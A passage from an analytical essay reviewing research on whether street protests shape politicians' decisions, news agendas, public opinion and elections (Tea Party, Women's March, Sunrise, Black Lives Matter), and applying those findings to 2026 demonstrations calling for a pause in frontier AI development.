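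In *The War at Home* (2002), McAdam and Su compared anti-war protests reported in the New York Times with votes in Congress on the Vietnam War between 1965 and 1973. They tested Lohmann's model against the rival idea that disruption forces concessions. On their reading of the model, large, moderate demonstrations should have led to more votes on the war and more votes for peace, and extreme protests to fewer of both.

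The results did not fit either theory well. Large demonstrations appeared to speed up voting but make pro-peace outcomes less likely. Protests with property damage or violence by demonstrators appeared to increase pro-peace voting but slow Congress down.

Later researchers have tended to cite the more encouraging half of the study's findings. Leuschner lists the study among those that link large protests to favourable outcomes, but the vote outcomes were less favourable. Wouters and Walgrave accurately cite it only for the faster pace.

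One possible explanation for the odd pattern is that large marches forced votes before the anti-war side had a majority. Another is that organisers called large marches when Congress was already about to vote against them, in which case the marches did not cause the defeats. It is hard to separate these explanations by studying changes over time in a single legislature. The pattern is still a useful warning that getting politicians to deal with an issue is different from getting them to vote for your side. The Belgian local politicians who took the 500 protesters' issue to their party might also have found that the party was against it.

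LaGina Gause, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, has evidence more favourable to the signalling idea. She argues that groups without much money, free time or good connections can protest only when an issue matters a great deal to their members, whereas groups with these resources can protest about almost anything. A legislator who wants to be re-elected should therefore pay more attention to the group with fewer resources, even if the two crowds are the same size.

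Gause (2020), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, tested this using votes in three Congresses from 1991 to 1997 and protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of people who did not protest. They were also more likely to support the preferences of protesters from racial and ethnic minorities, low-income groups and grassroots groups than those of better-resourced protesters. This is surprising because much research finds that politicians favour the affluent.

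However, Leuschner attributes these results mostly to Democrats, who shared the protesters' policy preferences, and to women in Congress. Gause's book *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022) concludes that a legislator's party, race or electoral vulnerability changes the strength of the response but seldom its direction. The two accounts are compatible if Republicans and men responded in the same direction but less strongly. The data also include only protests that the New York Times reported, and a newspaper is more likely to miss a gathering of 20 people than one of 20,000. Finally, policy may not change even when legislators vote the way protesters want. In Schmidt's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, Gause recalls that some legislators tried to change policing after the protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020, but ran into police unions and institutional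 rules.

### How the AI demonstrations look to a politician

By these standards, the AI demonstrations are small. Even the larger ones would mostly be smaller than the weak version of the protest in Wouters and Walgrave's clips. They are within the range Leuschner tested on local politicians. In that test, increasing the number of protesters from 10 to 500 got the issue discussed in the party but did not get the protesters a meeting.

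Politicians judge the size of a protest against what they expect, and low expectations probably helped the AI safety movement for a while. Anyone in Westminster who was used to AI protests of a few dozen people had reason to be surprised when about 300 marched in London in February 2026. Another march of that size will be less surprising because expectations have risen. In San Francisco, the September march was much smaller than the one in July, and a politician who did not notice that it was on a weekday could easily conclude that the movement was shrinking.

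The strength of the signal also depends on who attends. Someone who has attended every PauseAI protest since 2023 is, in Lohmann's terms, an extremist, and politicians learn almost nothing from seeing them at another. They may have learned more from the bookkeeper and the opponents of data centres who marched in London in December, because a politician would not have expected them at a march about AI a year or two earlier. If they came because of something that had happened to them, they are much closer to Lohmann's activist moderates.

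But the coalitions that attract such people also bring more demands. The early protests were united, because nearly everyone wanted a pause for the same reason. By November 2026, protesters in New York were also calling for an end to wars, much like the asylum march in the low-unity clip, which also called for peace in Syria. That extra demand lowered the march's ratings, even though hardly any Belgian politician objects to peace in Syria.

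In the Belgian clip experiment, unity had about as much effect as numbers, but the effect of numbers came from a tenfold increase in the crowd. On those estimates, a coalition that doubles a march from 300 to 600 but loses its single message probably loses more influence than it gains. Lohmann's model is more favorable to the larger march, since a crowd of 600 with many newcomers may reveal more about public opinion than 300 regulars. That argument is theoretical, though, while the evidence for unity comes from an experiment.

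Commitment is easier to see. Stop the AI Race has marched repeatedly, much like the protesters in the Belgian experiment's clip who had recently demonstrated and planned to do so again. Some activists have gone further by going on hunger strike or risking arrest. In the experiment, commitment had little effect except to make politicians slightly more likely to mention the protest to colleagues.

Gause's work offers limited support for such sacrifices because it is about groups that find any protest difficult for lack of resources. The AI researchers and students in San Francisco don't fit that description well. A hunger strike is extremely hard on the person who does it and clearly shows that this person cares, but it shows much less about how many voters care.

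Politicians also have to believe that the protesters could vote for them. The marchers who headed for Downing Street in December could plausibly worry a British government. The November rallies aimed at Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had less leverage, because hardly anyone marching in Paris, Berlin or Montreal could vote in an American election, and Xi does not face competitive elections. If those rallies affected either leader, it must have been in another way, such as through the protesters' own governments.

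Many politicians have no fixed view on pausing frontier AI, which is the most hopeful point for the AI groups. The Belgian politicians had argued about asylum for years, and Wouters and Walgrave expect protests on newer issues to have more room to change minds. The worked example is consistent with this: the politician who started at 50 percent moved by 25 points, and the one who started at 5 percent by only 9. But a politician without a settled view is just as open to a lobbyist from an AI company, or to a party leader who has decided that the country needs more data centres. And if the parties take sides on AI, as Sweden's have on independent schools, the politicians who listen to a crowd of 100 may mostly be those who already agree with it.

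## News coverage and the political agenda

Most politicians hear about protests against AI only from the press, if at all. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* quotes the sociologist Ruud Koopmans, who argues that authorities do not react to protests that the media have not reported, and often do not know about them.

Coverage can also make up for a protest's small size. Two dozen people outside an office reveal little about public opinion, but thousands of voters may see a television report about them, and politicians care what those voters see. In a parliamentary system, opposition members search the news for things to hold against the government, and within days one of them may question a minister, who has to answer. In the United States, the coverage might lead to a committee hearing. Political scientists call this agenda setting, a term that covers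 which issues get attention but not what anyone decides about them.

### Which protests get covered

*Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and three national television networks. The best predictors of coverage were the size of the demonstration and how much attention the media were already paying to its issue.

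According to the German-language article *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, the authorities in Washington approved 1,209 demonstrations in 1982 and 1,856, or about five a day, in 1991. More than half had fewer than 25 participants, and the national media ignored most of the demonstrations. By those standards, the march of two dozen people in San Francisco in September 2026 was a typical size, and a protest that small would normally get no national coverage.

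Belgian newspapers were similarly selective in the 1990s. Walgrave and Vliegenthart combined police archives with reports from the two national papers that covered protest most thoroughly. Of the demonstrations they found, 49 percent appeared only in the police archives. These averaged 566 participants, more than most AI marches have attracted. Demonstrations that appeared in the archives and both papers averaged 7,000.

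A small group may not be able to do much about its size, but it can choose when to protest. In 1991, protests about the Gulf War had a better chance of coverage because the war was already in the news. McCarthy and colleagues also found signs that television coverage of protests depended more on existing media attention to the issue in 1991 than in 1982. But a protest about an issue already in the news can add less to the attention it receives.

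Violence, or the prospect of it, also made coverage more likely in Washington. Arrests can appeal to editors in a similar way because they supply conflict and pictures. Novelty matters too. Walgrave and Vliegenthart note that newspapers lose interest partway through a wave of protests, while the police go on recording them. This is a problem for sustained protest because later marches are less newsworthy than the first.

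Coverage also depends partly on how convenient a protest is for journalists. Civil rights organisers in the 1960s often planned protests for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, for their voting rights campaign partly because nearby Montgomery had television stations.

### What followed demonstrations in Belgium

Walgrave and Vliegenthart tested whether demonstrations about an issue led to more attention for it. They sorted 3,839 Belgian demonstrations from 1993 to 2000 into 25 issues, such as education and the environment, and did the same with about 180,000 news items, 10,556 parliamentary questions, 5,088 cabinet decisions and 1,198 laws. They looked for an effect on television the same day, in newspapers the next day, in parliament and cabinet the following week, and in legislation over the next few months. They controlled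 for how much attention the issue had already been getting.

The study separates the number of demonstrations from their average size:

| Attention from | One more demonstration | 1,000 more people at the average demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Television news | No clear effect | +1.3% |
| Newspapers | +1.3% | +2.1% |
| Parliamentary questions | No clear effect overall | No clear effect |
| Cabinet decisions | +0.7% | No clear effect |
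| Laws passed | No clear effect | +0.9% |

Based on the size column, small protests would gain little attention by growing. If the effect is proportional, increasing a march from 24 people to 300 would raise newspaper attention to the issue by about 0.6 percent.

The effect in the frequency column is small in absolute terms, although it looks more promising as a percentage. The cabinet made about 0.67 decisions a week on the average issue, so an increase of 0.7 percent amounts to about one extra decision for every 200 demonstrations.

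Parliament did, however, respond to demonstrations on the issues of the so-called new social movements: the environment, transport, defence, development aid and energy. Each additional demonstration on one of these issues raised parliamentary attention to it by 12.6 percent. For the environment, which averaged about one question a week, that is roughly one extra question for every eight demonstrations. The effect on the cabinet was also stronger for these issues. Walgrave and Vliegenthart attribute this to the movements' position as outsiders. Peace campaigners, for example, relied mainly on street protest, while Belgian trade unions had other ways to reach ministers.

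PauseAI and similar groups are also outsiders with few members, so this is the most encouraging result for them. But the average demonstration in the data had about 1,050 participants, so the study doesn't show what one more demonstration of 30 people would do.

The effect of size on legislation is also uncertain. It is significant on a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase, but would not be on the more usual two-sided test. And the Vietnam votes in Congress suggest that more attention does not always bring the decision protesters want.

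Demonstrations influenced politics partly through news coverage. Larger demonstrations got more coverage, and more coverage of an issue led to more parliamentary questions and cabinet decisions about it. In a later study of six West European countries, *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues found that media coverage of protest affected which issues members of parliament asked about.

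Evidence on whether protests lead to congressional hearings is mixed. Walgrave and Vliegenthart cite one study in which Congress held more hearings on rights issues when there were more protests about them. In another, on women's issues, the protests followed the hearings.

### Headlines and speeches in the 1960s

Wasow (2020) studied the same route in the United States in *Agenda Seeding*, using Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Activists "seed" the agenda, in Wasow's term, when they push an issue into the news and stage events in ways that affect how reporters describe it.

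Wasow collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers and about 400,000 pages of congressional debates, and counted how often terms such as "civil rights" appeared each day. He then ran a Granger causality test, which checks whether yesterday's protests and headlines together predict today's headlines better than yesterday's headlines alone.

Nonviolent protests predicted more headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights the next day. Influence also seems to have run the other way, since headlines and speeches helped to predict other trends. Wasow then tested 18 relationships that should not have existed, such as whether nonviolent protests predicted headlines about riots. Only one was significant.

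This part of the study is observational, unlike Wasow's estimate of how violent protests affected the 1968 election, which uses rainfall as a natural experiment. Organisers may have timed marches for the day before a debate in Congress, in which case the speeches would have happened without the marches. The count also includes speeches by opponents, such as senators who denounced a civil rights bill.

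A more serious limitation for small protests is that Wasow's list of nonviolent protests comes from the New York Times index, so every protest on it had already made the news. The results suggest what may happen after a protest gets coverage, but not how often protests get covered.

Protesters' tactics affected how reporters framed a protest, meaning which parts of the story they emphasised and what kind of event they presented it as. Wasow compared 3,213 newspaper articles about a random sample of the protests. When protesters had been nonviolent, 46 percent of the articles containing the word "store" were about a boycott, sit-in or lunch-counter protest at a store. When protesters had used violence, 77 percent of the articles containing "store" also contained the word "riot".

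High public concern did not last, either. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast.

### The sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office

The Sunrise Movement, an American climate group launched by twelve young organisers in 2017, probably staged the best recent example of a small protest that got an idea onto the national agenda. On 13 November 2018, a week after the Democrats won back the House of Representatives, its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the party's leader there. They wanted a "Green New Deal", a programme to end the use of fossil fuels quickly while creating jobs.

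The Associated Press (2018) counted about 200 activists, and The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez joins climate change sit-in at Pelosi’s office* reported 150. Police arrested 51 of them, according to Democracy Now!'s *Police Arrest 51 Activists Demanding Climate Action from Pelosi* (2018).

The protest had most of what attracts reporters. It involved arrests, a conflict inside a party that had just won an election, and a link to the news, since wildfires had just killed dozens of people in Pelosi's home state of California. Above all, it included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was 29 and about to become the youngest member of Congress. She was protesting against her own party's leader before even taking her seat. *Six Swatties Arrested in Capitol Climate Change Protest* (2018), published in the Swarthmore student newspaper the Phoenix, reports that the protest, which 14 Swarthmore students attended,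 made national news when she arrived to give a speech.

Public Citizen's *No Green Deal* found only 12 national television news segments that mentioned the Green New Deal from 1 November to 27 December, eight of them on Fox News. Half of the 50 largest newspapers had not mentioned it at all. In December, only 17 percent of registered voters had heard even "a little" about it, according to Business Insider. These figures don't support the claim in The New Republic's *The Story Behind the Green New Deal’s Meteoric Rise* that every cable news reporter in the country was talking about the demand within weeks.

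News coverage surged in February 2019, when Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Green New Deal resolution in Congress. In *Fox News dominated prime-time cable coverage of the Green New Deal*, MacDonald counted 45 prime-time segments on three cable channels in five days. By April, 59 percent of registered voters had heard of the proposal.

Politicians responded before most of the public noticed. Common Dreams (2019) reported in January that 45 members of Congress supported the activists' proposal, while 82 percent of Americans in a poll had never heard of a Green New Deal. So the protest seems to have influenced politicians fairly directly, and what they did next brought most of the coverage. This is nearly the reverse of the usual sequence, in which coverage comes first.

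It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the sit-in. Public Citizen notes that several candidates had already campaigned on a Green New Deal and won. Ocasio-Cortez might well have introduced her resolution anyway, though perhaps with fewer supporters.

Much of the new attention was hostile. Fox broadcast 34 of the 45 segments in February, and fewer than half of those 34 mentioned climate change. Conservative Republicans were more than twice as likely as liberal Democrats to have heard "a lot" about the plan. In *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) tracked the widening split between the parties over these four months. For *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, McConnell (2022) surveyed 1,203 people in the rural American West two years later and found that calling a package of climate policies the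 Green New Deal lowered support for it by 9.1 percentage points.

The activists' immediate demand was a House committee to draft the plan. Before the sit-in, Pelosi had promised to revive an older climate committee. Public Citizen reports that on 28 December she effectively rejected the activists' committee in favour of a different one. Common Dreams (2018) quotes an ally of Sunrise who complained that the party had stripped the committee of the power to hold fossil fuel companies accountable.

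The Green New Deal never became federal law. Weigel (2026), in *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves*, reports that Ocasio-Cortez and Markey reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023 but not in the current Congress. Some states and cities have proposed or adopted parts of it. Sunrise's leaders helped write Joe Biden's climate platform, and its activists called the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which funded clean energy, a good start. Donald Trump's administration has since reversed much of that progress. Weigel still credits Sunrise with clear success in making climate change a more salient issue, so the group did much better at the early steps towards policy than at the later ones.

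Sunrise is also an example chosen after it had succeeded. Its founders learned their methods from Momentum, a training organisation. Two other groups that used the same training, Cosecha and If Not Now, never attracted as much public interest, according to The New Republic.

### How the press covers the AI demonstrations

The march in San Francisco on 17 September 2026, which Torrez put at about two dozen people, made the news on at least two continents. Africanews covered it in English and in French, the latter in *À San Francisco, des manifestants réclament une pause dans la course* (2026). In Romania, Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”* reported on it, citing the broadcaster Euronews. All three reports may stem from a single editorial decision, because they give nearly the same details in nearly the same order and Africanews is a sister channel of Euronews.

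Still, one such decision is more than most protests of that size got in Washington. The timing probably helped. OpenAI had just disclosed worrying behaviour by its models, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were all speaking at the Dreamforce conference. Reporters who wanted to cover the argument about AI could find both sides within a few streets of each other. But for the same reasons, AI would have been in the news that day without the march. The marchers mostly added a set of demands, which Africanews reported in full.

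Other outlets changed the message more. KTVU's *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on* (2026) called the march a protest against artificial intelligence, although the organisers object to the race to build more powerful systems. The only protester it quoted was Guido Reichstadter, one of the two founders Stop AI says it removed in 2025. "The next step is bodies in the street," Reichstadter said. The group that organised the march has kept to legal rallies, so a viewer could easily have misunderstood its methods.

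Coverage of the two earlier San Francisco marches varied in the same way. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026), on the March demonstration, accurately reported the demand for a conditional pause. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), on the July march, linked the protest to a surge in layoffs in its headline and explained only in the article that the group had a single demand, which was not about jobs. Reporters may find layoffs easier to explain than a pause that depends on what every rival does. A legislator who read only the headline might conclude that the marchers wanted help for laid-off workers.

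Some coverage is openly hostile. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, wrote about the San Francisco protest for the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection, with the word "protests" in quotation marks in a subheading. In Tilly's terms, this attacks the protesters' worthiness. If the panic is manufactured, politicians can ignore the people who seem to feel it. The Green New Deal shows that hostile outlets can also make an issue famous, though opponents may then define it.

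Ocasio-Cortez came to the sit-in, but no elected politician seems to have joined the AI groups' march in San Francisco in September. Neither Africanews nor KTVU mentions one.

There is no known count of how many AI demonstrations got press coverage, or of how much they got. The examples that are easy to find are the ones journalists chose to report. A better test would start from a list that does not depend on the press, as McCarthy and colleagues did with police records. PauseAI's own list of 15 early protests would be a reasonable place to start. A researcher could search the archives of national newspapers and broadcasters for each date and count how many of the 15 were covered.

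## What protests do to public opinion and votes

News coverage of a protest matters more to politicians if it changes what voters think or which of them vote. The best-known attempt to measure this is about the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, it held more than 500 rallies across the United States, attended by an estimated 440,000 to 810,000 people. Republicans won the House of Representatives in a landslide the following year. But places already turning towards the Republicans probably had bigger rallies.

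### The rainfall method

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter*, got round this problem with a natural experiment based on rain:

1. They sorted 2,758 counties into 588 that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the rallies and 2,170 that did not. Some places are wetter than others every April, so they compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain.
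2. They estimated how many people the rain kept at home. It cut attendance by 0.082 percent of a county's population, or about half of the average turnout.
3. They estimated how many votes the Republicans later lost. In the House elections of November 2010, Republican candidates received fewer votes in the rainy counties, by 1.04 percent of the population.

In a county of 100,000 people, rain kept 82 people away from the rally and reduced the Republican vote by 1,040, which is 12.7 votes for each missing protester. Madestam and colleagues get 12.59 using unrounded numbers.

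Votes were only one of the things that differed. The table shows how much higher each outcome was in places where it stayed dry.

| Outcome | Dry places compared with rainy ones |
|---|---|
| Population attending the 2010 Tea Party rallies | +0.065 points |
| People strongly supporting the Tea Party, October 2010 | +5.7 points |
| People's own estimate of how likely they were to vote in 2010 | +6.7 points |
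| Republican House votes, as a share of population | +1.04 points |
| Democratic House votes, as a share of population | No clear difference |
| Democratic members of the House retiring | +9.4 points |
| House members' conservative voting score in 2010, out of 100 | +3.2 to +4.3 |

Since Democratic votes hardly changed, most of the extra Republican votes probably came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home rather than from people who switched parties. The change in House members' scores is equivalent to about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union, a pressure group, scored that year. This effect is small, but few studies of protest have comparable evidence of a change in how sitting politicians voted.

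These results fit poorly with the signalling model. A politician who knows it rained should allow for the people who stayed at home, much as Lohmann's leader subtracts the extremists. Even a politician who forgot about the weather would learn more about voters over time, so the gap between dry and rainy districts should have shrunk. If anything, it was wider in 2010 than in 2009. Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies changed people's views and built local groups, and did not merely reveal opinions people already held.

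### What has to be true

The method requires rain to be unrelated to anything else that affected votes. Madestam and colleagues tested this and found that rain on the day of the rallies did not predict the results of the 2008 election, which had already happened.

The figure of 12.59 also depends on rain having affected later votes only by reducing attendance, which is harder to accept. People who attend a rally in the rain enjoy it less and may be less keen to do anything afterwards. Local newspapers in rainy areas also published about one article fewer on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20 to 25 percent. If reporters stayed away because of the weather rather than the small crowd, the division attributes to attendance some votes that coverage would have won. That would make the figure unreliable, but the comparison between dry and rainy places would still show that successful rallies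 mattered.

A third difficulty is that rain falls over large areas. If one storm soaks several states, the hundreds of wet counties in them are not independent observations, and those states may have been moving away from the Republicans for other reasons. As a placebo test, Madestam and colleagues calculated the "effect" of each of 627 rainy April days between 1980 and 2008 on the Republican vote in 2010. Rain on those days cannot have kept anyone away from a rally in 2009, so these false effects show how large a result chance alone can produce.

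On 3.7 percent of the placebo dates, rain appeared to hurt the Republicans more than it did on the real date, and on 9.1 percent its effect was larger in one direction or the other. By the usual 5 percent standard, the result for votes alone therefore passes the stricter form of the test only if you expected beforehand that rain would hurt Republicans. The evidence is stronger when all the outcomes are averaged. None of the 627 dates had a more negative average effect, and 2.9 percent had a larger one in either direction.

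### Why an extra marcher does not win 12 votes

The figure of 12.59 is quite uncertain even if every assumption holds, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 21. It also depends on crowd counts, which were as unreliable for the Tea Party as they are for the AI demonstrations. Madestam and colleagues averaged counts from three sources. If the highest count for each rally is right, rain kept away twice as many people as the average implies, and the same division gives about six votes per protester. Their estimate for the whole country, 3.2 to 5.8 million additional Republican votes, works out to about seven votes per protester.

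The method also measures only the effect of people who were unsure about attending, because committed activists come even in the rain. Those who were unsure may be more moderate than the regulars and have more friends they could persuade, so bringing another 50 regulars may not have the same effect.

The election came nineteen months after the rallies, so the estimate of 12 votes includes the effects of both the rallies and whatever the organisers they recruited did in the meantime. Dry counties had 13 percent more local Tea Party organisers by the summer of 2010, and their rallies that April were about twice as large as they would otherwise have been. A crowd that went home and did nothing more would presumably have won far fewer votes.

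### Three more protests

Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, tried the same method on the Women's March of 21 January 2017, when about three million people demonstrated across the country the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. This time rain made no difference to attendance, so they used an algorithm to select the best predictor from 50 measures of unusual weather, and it selected temperature. Fewer people marched where it was unusually warm, perhaps because they preferred to do other things outdoors.

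Female candidates' share of the vote in the 2018 House elections rose by about 10 percentage points for each additional 1 percent of a county's population that marched. The combined share for women and ethnic-minority candidates rose by about 13 points. Women in both parties gained, but the Democrats' overall share did not detectably change.

Larreboure and González's estimate of 13 points is a share of votes cast, and the comparable Tea Party figure is 18.8 points. They call their estimate remarkably similar to a Tea Party figure of 12.59, but that figure is a share of population.

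Temperatures on the same date in earlier years predicted neither attendance at the march nor votes, which is reassuring. The results are still fairly fragile. If unusual weather affected the election directly, an effect 18 percent as large as the total effect would be enough to make at least one main finding indistinguishable from zero.

Women's share of the vote also depends on whether any women are standing. In *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation*, Moresi compared places nearer to the marches with places further away. More conservative women entered Republican primaries near the marches, but this did not lead to election wins. Democratic women ran and won regardless of distance. So some of the apparent change in voters' preferences may have been a change in who was on the ballot.

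The first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, was far larger, with a reported 20 million participants (The Daily Climate, *Earth Day 1970*). *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) found that places with unusually bad weather that day had weaker support for the environment 10 to 20 years later, especially among people who had been of school age. In a comparison similar to the one between dry and rainy counties for the Tea Party protests, better weather raised support by about 0.9 points overall, which could be due to chance, and by 1.7 points among people who had been under 20.

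Bad weather on Earth Day was also linked to more carbon monoxide in the air and more birth defects in the following decades. Carbon monoxide was the only one of five pollutants to show a clear effect, so that result may be due to chance. The association with birth defects is much stronger statistically, and rain on other dates showed no such link. However, the effect on babies' health is much clearer than the effect on attitudes that supposedly caused it, which is a little odd.

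Comparing rainy and dry counties cannot measure Earth Day's effect on national policy. The University of Notre Dame's *Study of Earth Day at 50* credits the day's momentum with the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency and the passage of the Clean Air Act. Both applied in rainy and dry counties alike, so the comparison would miss them even if Earth Day was the only reason they happened.

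The last case is the Black Lives Matter protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. In *Weather to Protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used rainfall to estimate that the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote rose by 3.3 points for each additional 1 percent of a county's population that protested.

Klein Teeselink and Melios's study failed its placebo test. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, nearly a month before Floyd's death, appeared to have almost the same effect on the election as rain during the protests. Six of the nine placebo periods gave a statistically significant result, when at most one should have by chance. They suggest that a wet May tends to follow a wet April, so rain in one period partly stands in for rain in another. That could be right, but the same pattern would appear if rainy regions were moving away from the Democrats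 for an unrelated reason, so the study does not establish that the protests won any votes.

*Can the Black Lives Matter Movement Reduce Racial Disparities* (2023) confirms that rain kept people away from the Black Lives Matter protests. It also tests whether the protests affected medical crowdfunding, in which people ask strangers online to help with their bills. It finds no local effect on donations overall, donations to Black people or the gap in donations between Black people and others.

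### Pooling the results

In 2025, one reviewer of these natural experiments combined the Tea Party and Women's March estimates, leaving out the Black Lives Matter study because it failed a placebo test. The reviewer disclosed having donated to PauseAI US and hoping that protests work. The average effect was 11.95 points of vote share for each 1 percent of the population protesting. This average is closer to the Women's March figure for women candidates than to the Tea Party's 18.8 because the Women's March estimate is more precise.

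Two studies are very few to average, especially since one measures votes for a party and the other measures votes for women in any party.

Publication bias may also make protest look more effective than it is. Researchers who find that a protest had no effect may not write it up, or journals may reject the paper. To see how much this could matter, the reviewer added two imaginary studies, each as precise as one of the real ones but with an effect of zero. The average effect fell to about 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

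This test is deliberately harsh, since nobody knows whether two such unpublished studies exist. The reviewer remained 90 percent confident that protests work in certain contexts, but the estimate itself is not very reliable if two hypothetical studies can halve it.

### Fourteen waves of protest

A better protection against publication bias is to study every large protest of a period and report all the results. Gethin and Pons (2024) did roughly that in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*. They used a database of about 110,000 protests, nearly all those held in the United States between January 2017 and May 2022, to identify 14 sudden waves of protest over issues including gun control, immigration, the climate, abortion and other women's rights, and racism.

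An earlier version of the paper, Gethin and Pons's *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), describes the waves in detail. The largest, the first Women's March, drew over four million people within two weeks. The smallest two had fewer than 30,000 recorded participants each. All 14 waves were liberal, so the study includes no modern equivalent of the Tea Party.

To measure opinion, Gethin and Pons used several surveys, one of which questioned about 1,000 people every day for a year and a half. They made three kinds of comparison:

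- the whole country before and after each wave began
- the same, but only for the six waves that no particular event had set off
- counties with more protest and counties with less, before and after.

Each method has a weakness that another makes up for. A national change might be due to whatever provoked the protests rather than the protests themselves. Comparing counties deals with that problem, but it misses any effect that television spread evenly across the country.

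In all three comparisons, protests caused a large increase in tweets and Google searches about their issue, but interest was back to normal within two weeks. The share of Americans who named the issue as one of the country's most important problems also rose when measured before and after protests began, but this increase almost vanished in the other two comparisons. The events that triggered the protests probably made people more concerned, rather than the protests themselves.

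Most of the results showed no detectable effect on policy views or voting intentions, and the surveys were large enough to rule out all but small effects.

The latest version of the paper adds official election results and the behaviour of politicians, including the policies they proposed and adopted, and finds minimal effects on these too. Social Change Lab had little evidence to draw on when it reviewed protests' effects on policy in 2022. A systematic study of recent American protest waves is now available, and it mostly finds little effect on legislation. Gethin and Pons found no general backlash, except when protests became violent.

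The one clear exception was the wave of protests after George Floyd's death, which increased both legislative activity on racial issues and support for the Democratic Party. In the earlier version of the paper, Gethin and Pons warned that some of the effects on opinion and voting intentions depended on how they did the analysis.

### Has protest lost its force?

The simplest way to reconcile these studies is that protest used to work and no longer does. Earth Day was in 1970 and the Tea Party rallies were in 2009, while Gethin and Pons's data start in 2017. *How Protests Can Swing Elections*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes an analysis of House elections from 1960 to 1990. A wave of liberal protest in a district was associated with a 2 percent gain for the Democratic candidate and a 6 percent loss for the Republican. Conservative protests had the reverse pattern.

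Protests may be less effective than they used to be. Gethin and Pons note that many recent protests were spontaneous, spread through social media and had no stable leadership, which makes it harder to press a consistent demand for long. Social media may also have made a large turnout weaker evidence of organisers' effort, since they no longer need to spend months telephoning people and printing leaflets. Gethin and Pons also cite evidence that non-violent campaigns have reached their lowest success rate in more than a century, although those figures come mainly from campaigns to bring down governments or win independence, which is much harder than winning a new law.

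But the dates do not fit very well, because there is at least some evidence that the Women's March and the Floyd protests, both from the supposedly weak period, had an effect. Nobody seems to have applied Gethin and Pons's method to the 1960s or the 2000s. It might show that most waves from those decades also had little effect, which would be easy to miss because people mostly remember the successful protests, such as Earth Day in 1970.

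Size does not explain much either. By Gethin and Pons's count, the Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the March for Our Lives, which demanded gun control, all had more participants than the Floyd protests. None of them had a consistent effect on opinion.

The Floyd protests may have stood out because of the event that provoked them. Millions of people watched a video of a police officer killing a man, and many would have changed their views about the police even if nobody had marched. Gethin and Pons cite research by Reny and Newman, who found that racial attitudes became much more liberal across the country, but no more so in areas with more protest. One would expect this if the killing and the news about it mattered more than the marches, or if the marches worked mainly through national television.

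In Austin, Texas, residents could say online how they would change the city's budget. Gelauff and Goel (2023), in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*, found that opinion on police funding moved much further there in 2020 than it had in 14 comparable exercises elsewhere. The shift was not explained by a change in who took part, and it persisted in 2021. The gap between the two sides also widened. These findings do not separate the effect of the protests from that of George Floyd's murder.

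Legislatures had reacted similarly to an earlier wave of protests. Political Science Now's *Will the Recent Black Lives Matter Protests Lead to Police Reform* reports that American states passed three times as many police reform bills in 2014 as in 2013, and 12 times as many in 2015. There were large protests in 2014 over police killings in Ferguson and elsewhere, and newspaper coverage of policing also rose steeply. But legislators were reacting to the killings and the coverage as well as the protests.

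Gethin and Pons prefer another explanation for the Floyd exception, that rule-breaking protests have more impact than orderly ones. That is possible, but the Floyd protests were also unusual in their trigger and media coverage, and a single exception cannot show which of these mattered.

Polarisation could explain the weak results since 2017. By then, most Americans who cared about guns, immigration or Donald Trump had chosen a side, and a march was unlikely to change their minds. The environment was a much less partisan issue in 1970. If this is right, protests about newer issues should have more effect, and Wouters and Walgrave expected the same pattern among politicians. The Tea Party is a problem for this theory, because its rallies were partisan from the start yet have the largest estimated effect of all. However, they seem to have worked mainly by getting sympathisers to vote, which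 polarisation need not prevent.

Some of the studies seem to disagree only because they measured different things. Larreboure and González found that the Women's March helped women candidates but not the Democrats as a party. Gethin and Pons found no consistent effect on policy views or support for Trump. Both could easily be right. Attitudes and policy can even move in opposite directions. Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, found that non-violent Black protesters received less approval than non-violent white ones, but were the only non-violent protesters policymakers responded to.

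A difference in methods could also make protests look weaker in Gethin and Pons's study, because more than half of the events in their database have no crowd estimate and count as zero. Errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller. In both the Tea Party and Women's March studies, simply comparing places with larger and smaller protests gave a lower estimate of the effect than the method based on weather. The errors in Gethin and Pons's data cannot be too serious, though, because the same data clearly showed that people tweeted more in counties with more protest.

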